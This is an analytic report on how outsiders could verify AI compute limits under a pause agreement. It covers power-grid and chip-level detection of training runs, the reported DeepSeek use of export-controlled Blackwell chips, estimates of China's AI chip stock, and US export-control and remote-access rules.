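Kimpson and colleagues took measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips and considered an inspector who had a perfect meter and knew what work the operator had declared. In the worst case, the inspector could not rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This is an upper bound, but one deceptive schedule still hid at least 0.41 times the capacity. The bound fell to about 0.06 only under the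 strictest conditions, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work. A foreign agency with stolen power records would know even less than this inspector because it would have no declaration.

A data center's heat can reveal at most what its total power use does. In practice it reveals less, because cooling systems smooth out changes that last only a second, and a satellite takes single images hours or days apart. No published experiment seems to have used heat alone to tell training from inference.

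### Power swings that reach the grid

The rhythm of a training run's power demand is much more distinctive than the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which demand drops by about 30% while the chips exchange results. At that rate, demand from a cluster of 100,000 H100s drawing 140 MW would swing by roughly 40 MW at every training step.

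Grid operators worry about swings of this size because they can make the network oscillate. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites a May 2026 alert from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The alert named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause such oscillations. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) notes that the oscillations can spread across an entire interconnected grid. Ko and Zhu (2025) reproduced this effect in simulations of two North American grids in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In principle, then, a sensor might detect a training run from far away.

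The closest thing to a real demonstration comes from Virginia. In *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a review not yet peer-reviewed, Cheerla (2026) describes a year of measurements by the utility Dominion, which included a swing that repeated about every 2.5 seconds. Analysts first took it for a grid stability fault and later traced it to the rhythm of a data center's work. Dominion was using its own instruments on its own network, and the review does not establish that the work was AI training.

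An outsider could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from another episode in the same review. For about two hours, an area of Dominion's network with many data centers produced a much faster oscillation, of almost 15 cycles per second. The owner of one facility confirmed that its backup power equipment was the cause, but a foreign analyst would have had nobody to ask.

To try this in China, a foreign agency would need the utility's data or its own sensors on the Chinese grid. Cheerla notes that wide-area monitoring can detect the sudden loss of a large load from changes in voltage. A training run would produce a fainter signal, since 40 MW is about one part in 30,000 of China's average electricity demand. But the signal would repeat for weeks, which would make it easier to find. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a distant sensor can single out one training run.

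The signal may also shrink for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The American utility Southern Company limits slow swings at a data center's grid connection to 10 MW, so a cluster that swings by 40 MW would have to smooth its demand, for instance with batteries. If Chinese utilities set similar limits, operators would remove much of the evidence by complying.

Grid data might help detect training runs spread over several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether power demand from data centers on different substations rises and falls together. If demand at ten substations varies independently and by similar amounts, the largest pattern they share should account for about a tenth of the total variation. A share close to 100% would mean that demand at all ten was rising and falling together. This method also needs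 the utility's data, and existing monitoring systems treat each substation separately.

### Experiments that recognize training

Researchers have become quite good at recognizing training from measurements taken close to the chips. Rahman and Tajdari used the power, temperature and activity readings that Nvidia chips already produce (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson used a similar probe, but first recorded only permitted work and then flagged anything that looked different (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham consider one meter for a whole site in their paper on data center power.

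| Study | Where the readings come from | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% of workloads classified correctly |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | 930 five-second recordings | 97% classified correctly |
| Kimpson | Power supply of one chip | 23.4 hours of recordings | All 188 hidden episodes of training found, usually within seconds |
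| Kimpson and colleagues | Power input of the whole site | Simulated | At least 96% of undisguised runs found |

None of these methods works without access to the site. In the two studies that used probes, somebody has to enter the data center and attach the probe. Both studies describe the signal as measurable without the operator's cooperation, but this means only that the outsider doesn't have to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably need to keep monitoring on site. Rahman and Tajdari's method needs even more from the host, because the readings come from chips that the operator controls, and the hardware would have to guarantee that the readings are genuine.

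Kimpson's method requires access twice, once to record the permitted work and again to monitor the chips. It depends heavily on the first recording. If inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, so they at least know something is wrong. If the recording includes training, the monitor can miss later training.

The meter for a whole site comes closest to what a foreign agency might obtain by itself. It would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ordinary billing records are far too coarse. Overheating chips and network delays also keep changing the pace of the training steps, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar that follows a faint tone as its pitch drifts.

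The researchers set the method to give a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods. A day contains 288 such periods, so a data center that was only serving customers would set off about three false alarms a day. For longer monitoring, they combined the results of many periods into a single judgment, which reduced the chance of a false alarm to about one in a thousand per site per day.

They also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. Only one hid much of it, and even then the day-long test caught 87% of the runs. In small experiments, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed for the same result. That matters for a pause, because a cheater who has to use twice as many chips progresses more slowly. But the experiments used a tiny model, and the researchers don't know whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model.

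The method can also flag harmless work. It detects a regular schedule, which some permitted jobs have, such as using a finished model to process a large batch of documents. It would also flag small training runs that the agreement allowed. Batteries between the chips and the meter could hide the schedule completely. Inspectors could respond by putting a second meter between the batteries and the chips, but an agency measuring the grid from outside could not.

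The biggest weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues tested detection only on simulated power data. Companies keep power measurements from whole data centers secret, and a single chip is a poor substitute because it never has to wait for other chips. On one A100, the swing was only about 0.4% of the chip's power. The researchers plan to test the method on real training runs that use many chips.

### Network traffic, intercepts and informants

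Most of a training run's traffic stays inside the building, but the traffic in and out still provides some evidence. A data center that serves millions of people exchanges data with them all day, so a site that used a lot of power but had little outside traffic might be training a model. It might also be running a finished model for its owner's engineers. Encryption would hide the content of the traffic but not its volume.

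A training run spread over several cities would be easier to detect, because the sites have to exchange results over long-distance cables. But those cables would be inside China, so an agency would need access to them or to a Chinese network operator's systems. No public experiment has shown that monitoring these cables can reveal a real training run.

Intercepted messages and human sources can reveal what the physical signals leave out. An engineer's emails might give the size of a model, the type of chip and the date training began, or mention a failed run that the company never announced. Such sources can also warn of a run before it starts, while the company is still ordering equipment and assigning staff. Outsiders can sometimes intercept messages from abroad, but an informant has to be close to the project, or at least to its suppliers.

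Outsiders find it hard to judge how reliable these sources are. An informant may repeat a rumor or have a grudge, and an agency that publishes its evidence may lose the source. The accusation that DeepSeek used banned chips is a valuable case because an American official made a specific claim about a Chinese training run and outsiders could later check part of it.

### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

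The news outlet The Information, citing six people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. The chips were from the Blackwell generation, which American rules bar from export to China.

Those people said that data centers in Southeast Asia bought the servers legally, and that Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then took the servers apart, moved them through customs under false pretenses and put them back together in China. The dealers reportedly preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to transport. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers" but followed up on every report of possible smuggling.

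On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official similarly said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips and that the chips were probably in its data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official would not say how the government had got this information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, but expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

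The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reported that Nvidia declined to comment, DeepSeek did not respond, and a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

Reuters had expected the model as early as the following week, but DeepSeek released V4 in April, in a smaller Flash version and a larger Pro version. Technical evidence followed on November 12 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. In it, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published numbers that make up the models and concluded that DeepSeek had started both versions on Blackwell chips.

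DePue's method relies on the random numbers that a model contains before training begins. A computer generates them from a starting value called a seed, and their arrangement in the model depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes most of these numbers, but a few remain almost intact. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement to find one that reproduced the remaining numbers. The best match for V4-Flash pointed to chips with 148 cores, and the best match for V4-Pro pointed to chips with 152. Both types of chip belong to the Blackwell generation.

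The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The strength of such a result is measured in sigma, or how far it stands above random variation. With so many combinations, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma. For the six Chinese models that DePue linked to Blackwell, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. On an actual Blackwell chip, DePue reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers from V4-Flash, and an older H100 could not reproduce them, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

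Outside confirmation is still limited. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he doesn't name, checked his results. According to a November 14 analysis cited by Soha, the public code did not yet include data for V4-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

The numbers also cannot show where the chips were. A Chinese company can rent Blackwells in another country over the internet, so the finding neither confirms the claim about Inner Mongolia nor proves smuggling. It also doesn't show that the chips used to start training the model were used for the rest, since a developer can use different chips at different stages. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Huawei chips had been used to refine a DeepSeek model, but noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling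 with training.

### How much Washington knew, and when

The official was probably right about the type of chip, and made the claim about two months before the model came out. DePue's finding makes a lucky guess less likely, since several other leading Chinese companies were still releasing models that matched older Nvidia chips. The public evidence for the location and the smuggling still comes only from anonymous sources. The official's prediction that DeepSeek would remove the signs was at best partly right, because DePue still found some.

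The case doesn't show that American intelligence discovered the training run on its own. The Information had already published the main allegation, and the official may have relied on its sources, on Nvidia's suppliers or on an intercepted message. If the two reports share a source, they are weaker evidence than they appear. The official also spoke during a dispute in Washington over whether to let Nvidia sell more chips to China, which gave people on both sides a reason to talk to the press.

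When the official spoke, Reuters expected the model's release within days, so most of the training was presumably over. Unemployment Labs estimates that the main run took two to three months for V4-Pro and six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. If a pause had forbidden the run, a government that learned of it that late could have objected or retaliated, but the other side would already have had the model. The US government may have known much earlier and said nothing. The Information's sources described the training as still in progress, so at least some outsiders knew in time.

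The run was also small enough to be hard to find in satellite images. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro was trained on roughly 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips. A cluster of 2,500 would use about 4.5 MW if it drew as much power per chip as Meta's GB200 cluster. That is below the 10 MW at which software has reliably recognized data centers. If the estimate is right, informants were more useful here than photographs would have been.

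DeepSeek's R1 had surprised senior American officials a year earlier, and perhaps Washington watched the company more closely after that. But DeepSeek was by then one of the most famous AI companies in the world, and it was buying through dealers who had to work with many other people. A project that already owned its chips would not leave a trail of purchases.

### What a published model reveals

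When a developer publishes a model, outsiders can estimate how much compute went into it:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learned from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the formula counts only those.

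DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is more than three times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but a third of the European Union's threshold. Under the treaty, publishing such a model would be evidence of a violation.

Analysts can then estimate how many chips the developer used. At 35% of its peak speed, a chip like the H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have needed about 53 days at that rate. Unemployment Labs instead started from the training time and estimated 2,000 to 2,500 chips. That range includes the disclosed number, but the number was already public. Estimates for newer models are much less certain. The plausible range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000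 chips, because nobody outside the company knows how long the training took or how efficiently the chips ran.

The formula also depends on what the developer reports. Anyone who has the model can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens usually comes from the company. If it reported half the true number, the estimate would be half the true compute. A company could underreport tokens to appear under a threshold, and outsiders would have no easy way to check the number from the model itself.

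The estimate also omits failed runs and experiments. DePue warns that his figures cover only the final training runs, and a developer may try many versions before settling on one. This earlier work could matter as much to a pause as the final run, because it is how researchers find better methods.

The surviving random numbers can sometimes show how models are related. Unemployment Labs found that Kimi K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, began with the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be K3 with further training. Such evidence could help verify an agreement that restricted further training of existing models. But the method requires the model's actual numbers, so it can't be used on a model that the company keeps on its own servers.

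### Government tests and signs of copying

Governments can test published models too. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. Tests like these show what a published model can do, but not how much compute its developer used or whether the developer has a better model it hasn't released. Under a pause, a company could keep publishing modest models while secretly working on a stronger one, and the test results would make its progress look slower than it was.

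American companies can also get information from the records of their own services. Developers can train a new model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Distilling a model such as Anthropic's Claude requires sending it large numbers of questions, and Anthropic can look for suspicious patterns in its customers' accounts. According to Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek ha usato le GPU Blackwell aggirando il ban*, Anthropic concluded that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had copied some of Claude's abilities this way. OpenAI has made similar accusations, and the official who spoke to Reuters repeated them.

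This evidence requires no access to China, and it may arrive while the developer is still collecting training data. Most other signals available from abroad arrive later or reveal less about what a company is trying to build. But Anthropic had campaigned against chip sales to China and had an interest in the conclusion, and outsiders can't examine the customer records behind it. Bulk questioning also reveals little about the size of the training run that follows.

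Copying makes the other estimates less reliable. A model that has learned from Claude may perform better than its own compute would suggest, so a tester who inferred compute from performance would overestimate it. A developer secretly breaking a pause could also learn from models that anyone can download, and then no American company would have a record of the questions.

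## Whether China's AI chips can be counted

A good count of China's AI chips would set an upper bound on the computing power a secret project could have, wherever it was. It would also include chips that satellites can't see because they are stored in a warehouse. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists stockpiling among the ways Chinese companies have responded to American export controls, along with smuggling and building data centers abroad, including in Mexico and Malaysia.

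The account that an analyst has to fill in is short:

chips available = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production + capacity rented abroad − chips retired

Sellers' records cover legal imports fairly well. The other terms are estimates, and those for smuggled chips and rented capacity are very rough.

### What an error in the count is worth

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which divides the world's AI compute among the companies that own it. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to put the number of chips manufactured at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to named companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

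These figures are in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI calculates them by dividing each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. The number of physical chips would be much higher, especially in China. ChinaTalk counts 1,495,352 Nvidia H20s, which amount to only 223,658 H100-equivalents. The H20 is also better at running finished models than the conversion suggests, because it has fast memory.

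The entry for China combines the chips of all companies based there. It records who bought the chips, but not where they are or what they are used for.

An error of 10% in that entry would be 112,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site and enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 26 days. Much smaller errors would matter under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A 1% error could hide a cluster able to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in a day, and a 0.1% error could hide one able to do so in about ten days. No national estimate is likely to be that accurate. Counting chips can therefore put an upper bound on the size of a secret project, but it can't rule out one that breaks a limit as low as the treaty's.

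Koopmanschap and Barten calculate such a ceiling for the whole world. They expect that analysts could trace all but roughly a million of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner. No hidden cluster could be much larger than that, but a million H100-equivalents is about ten times the size of a very large cluster.

Even the estimate of the world total has changed by amounts that are large compared with China's count. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April Epoch AI found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents, equal to 5% of the world total and almost as much as the entire entry for China. The total also goes out of date quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

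### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest quantity to estimate because Nvidia is a listed company and has to report its sales. Epoch AI starts with the share of Nvidia's data center revenue that came from China. This was about 19% while Nvidia was selling the H800, a Chinese-market version of the H100 that the US government banned in October 2023. It was about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025, when Nvidia made most of its H20 sales. Epoch AI applies these shares to its estimates of total sales, then repeats the calculation with many plausible inputs to get a median and a range.

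Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The chips may therefore start running weeks or months after the sale appears in its accounts.

Imports in 2026 depend heavily on one chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, used to deny licenses to sell such chips to China by default. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that policy with case-by-case review. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them would add as much to China's total computing power as about 670,000 H20s.

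### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

The bottom of the range is therefore close to what the evidence already shows, and the rest of the range depends on what share of smuggling comes to light. The median implies that known cases make up a little under half of the total, and the top of the range implies less than a fifth. Nobody knows the true share, because smuggling that leaves no trace can't be counted.

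Earlier estimates were in physical chips and covered a shorter period. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cited independent reports that added up to between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Singapore authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

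Some of the evidence covers only plans, such as Quartz's report that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him. Weight may not be much of an obstacle to diverting chips, because the dealers in the DeepSeek case reportedly preferred smaller servers with eight chips.

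Smuggling an Nvidia chip into China doesn't change the world total, because the chip was already counted under its first buyer, probably in "Other." Epoch AI left smuggled chips out of the Chinese total until April 30, 2026. The 1.12 million figure appears to exclude them, because it is about 5.5% of the world total and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gave "just over 5%" for Chinese companies before the change. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips raises the figure by nearly 60%, to about 1.8 million.

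### Huawei's output and its shortage of memory

Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Unlike Nvidia, it doesn't publish sales figures for its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that Huawei made about 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Huawei's reported target for 2025 was 400,000 chips across the 910B and the newer 910C.

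A production target may differ from actual output, and the unit being counted is ambiguous. Each 910C combines two processors like the one in a 910B, so a count of processors could be twice as high as a count of finished chips.

By the end of 2025, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, largely because official Nvidia sales had paused, according to Epoch AI's introduction to its explorer. This comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate what they achieve in practice. Epoch AI says many Ascend chips have defects and the supply is split among many developers, which makes large training runs harder. In June 2025, RAND put the number of models trained on Huawei hardware at fewer than ten.

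Analysts can check production estimates against the supply of parts. An AI chip needs one or more processors, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, and advanced packaging that joins everything together. The scarcest part sets the limit:

finished chips ≤ the smallest of (working processors ÷ processors per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes China's access to advanced processor manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging as "severely constrained." For Huawei, memory is probably the tightest limit. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three producers of HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. If each chip needs eight stacks of HBM, a million stacks limit Huawei to 125,000 chips, however many processors it has ready.

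An analyst who knew how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei had could calculate a ceiling on its AI chip output without seeing inside its factories. This works best while the memory comes from a few foreign companies that keep sales records. As Chinese companies make more of it, outsiders will have to estimate their production as well.

### Capacity rented abroad and chips retired

Chinese companies also rent AI chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best chips, but renting them appeared to be allowed.

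The amount they rent is the least certain term. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts with the roughly 16 million that American cloud companies own and subtracts what American AI developers might rent. The upper figure is therefore closer to the total available for rent than to an estimate of what Chinese customers use. The Institute for Progress estimate of about a million is near the bottom of this range.

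The cloud companies may know the answer, but apparently they don't share it with the public or the US government. Chips abroad are less useful for secretly breaking a pause, because the operator or the host government can switch them off.

Retirement has made little difference to the count so far. IFP finds that older generations of AI chips have been used to train frontier models for roughly four years. Most of China's chips date from 2022 or later, so few would have reached that age by the end of 2025. Even a chip too old for frontier work could still train a smaller model that a strict agreement would forbid. A verifier should therefore subtract only chips shown to be broken or destroyed.

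### Adding up the account

| Term | H100-equivalents | Range | How analysts estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production, through 2025 | 1.12 million | Widest for Huawei's chips | Nvidia's accounts and reports of Huawei's output |
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Known cases plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Capacity rented abroad, 2026 | About 1 million | 670,000 to 9 million | American cloud capacity minus known uses |
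| Chips retired | Close to zero | Rises after about 2026 | Typical working life |

The central estimates add up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.8 million belong to Chinese companies. Two ChinaTalk writers reached similar totals by different methods and didn't compare numbers until both had finished. One added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and cloud access, and got 2.7 million. The other estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million, but calls this estimate partly guesswork and warns that both totals could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

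The Institute for Progress puts the total at 4.6 million, including about a million abroad. That leaves 3.6 million in China, twice as many as in the table. Some of the difference may be due to imports and production in 2026, which the table leaves out. The gap of 1.8 million chips is 18 times the size of a hidden cluster of 100,000 that a monitor might need to detect.

The Chinese government publishes totals of national computing power, but they don't establish how many AI chips China has. They are in exaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations per second, and one exaflop equals about 1,000 H100s when measured with 16-bit numbers but only about 500 with 8-bit numbers. A total may also include ordinary servers or capacity that is not yet in use. It covers machines in China, whereas Epoch AI counts what Chinese companies own. If Beijing published a list of sites and chip models, analysts could check it against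 their own estimates, but they can do little with a single national number.

### What export-control records capture

The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, explains why the US government has so much of this information. Designers of the most advanced AI chips everywhere use American technology, and since 2022 exporters have needed a license to send the fastest ones to China. The fact sheet also lists gaps in the controls, including resale through third countries and unresolved rules on how foreign chip factories screen their customers.

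A license application is probably the best single record of a legal sale, because it identifies the chips and the buyer. For the H200, the exporter must also certify that the buyer has adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to the Federal Register. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Chinese importer must vet its own customers and keep banned organizations from using the chips remotely.

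Once the chips are in China, this system relies on what the importer reports. American officials can ask to inspect the chips where they are installed, but such an end-use check requires the Chinese government's cooperation. If Beijing refused, American officials would know who had bought the chips but not whether they were still where they had been installed.

The license records also have a gap. The license requirement has covered Chinese-owned companies outside China since 2023, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a broader set of rules on AI chips, and some exporters apparently concluded that they could sell to these companies without a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified that they still needed one, Quartz (2026) reported. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that it was unclear how many chips had been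 shipped in the meantime. These chips are hard to classify in a count of China's chips, because Chinese companies own them but may never have brought them into China.

Customs data can reveal trade missing from the license records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price in the CNAS case, about $50,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 64,000 chips.

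That is a maximum for chips at that price, since many servers contain no AI chips. The two countries may also classify the same shipment differently. If a server goes from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Investigators can use a mismatch like this to decide which companies and ports to look at, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

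Prosecutions provide more detail, because an indictment may name the companies, the chip model, the quantity and the route. But they cover only smugglers who were caught, often long after the chips arrived. A prosecution in 2026 may correct the estimate for 2024 but not help count the chips arriving now.

### Chinese procurement documents

Some of the evidence comes from the Chinese government's public records. C4ADS (2026) searched them and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the buyers obtained them through companies that lacked the proper credentials.

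Fifty-six chips would fill only seven eight-chip servers. The documents are therefore almost no help in estimating the total, but they identify buyers and middlemen that a trade database would not show. An investigator could follow those middlemen to larger customers.

Procurement documents can also reveal chips that license applications don't record. In May, C4ADS (2026) described a 2024 contract for a vocational school in Xinjiang, run by a paramilitary organization under American sanctions. The contract specified American processors and graphics cards to track students' movements and meals. These chips were too weak to need a license as AI chips, so no application would have recorded them. They would matter little for training a frontier model, but an agreement with a very low limit might have to consider chips like these.

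Public tenders are a poor way to find a deliberate violation. Officials publish them because purchasing rules require it, and the government could exempt a secret project. Private companies such as DeepSeek don't have to publish most of their purchases.

### The November 2026 rule on data centers abroad

A new American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, could make rented capacity much easier to count. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centers that already provide such computing have until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

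The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits:

one H100 ≈ 1,000 × 16 = 16,000

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Under the assumptions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 750 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. Someone renting chips could therefore stay below the licensing threshold and still do enough computing to break the treaty.

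Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share work. A company might stay below the threshold by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, so an operator would need to know what its customer was running.

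Exporters' records may be more useful for counting chips than their licenses. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how each data center checks its customers, including whether they have Chinese owners. If a data center won't provide this information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

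Suppliers now also need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if someone reports the shipments. Katten says the recipients must report every month, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter must report. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A government in Southeast Asia can thus provide some of the records that Beijing would not.

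It is unclear whether the rule will survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. BIS now maintains that the existing rules prohibited such rentals in 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The claim could also discourage operators from revealing how much computing power they rented to Chinese customers, since they might be admitting to a violation.

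### Chips that report their location

Chips that could prove their location would make smuggling much harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip has. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

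maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away, so it could be in Malaysia but not in China. A slow response proves much less, because the delay may come from a busy network.

The method shows where a chip is only while the chip is connected. If a thousand chips in Malaysia stopped responding, their owner might have smuggled them to China, put them in storage or lost the network connection. But inspectors in Malaysia could visit the building and find out without Beijing's permission.

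The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make such features compulsory by requiring exporters to equip controlled AI chips with a way to verify their location. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Even if the requirement became law, it would not cover Huawei's chips or the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have already brought into China. Chinese buyers might also prefer Huawei's chips to ones that report to a foreign server.

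### Whether export controls make the chips harder to count

Export controls provide much of the information about China's AI chips, but they may also be making it less complete. When a Chinese company buys from Nvidia, the sale appears in an American company's accounts. If controls lead it to buy from Huawei instead, outsiders have to rely on leaks and estimates of factory output. RAND expects the controls to strengthen parts of China's chip industry, and Xi Jinping has called for "self-reliance" in AI hardware.

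Public information about the use of Chinese chips is sparse. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform. Among notable developers, only Zhipu AI had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. News reports have said that DeepSeek uses them too, but its technical documents don't mention it. Epoch AI assigns all Ascend chips to China because it has seen no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. This is reasonable for a national total, but it doesn't show which companies have the chips.

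Smuggling is better evidence that the controls have made counting harder. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have had no reason to smuggle the chips, and the sales would have appeared in Nvidia's accounts. The estimated range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than the whole estimate for legal imports and domestic production. Allowing sales of the H200 may move some of this trade back into the records, though China would also get more computing power.

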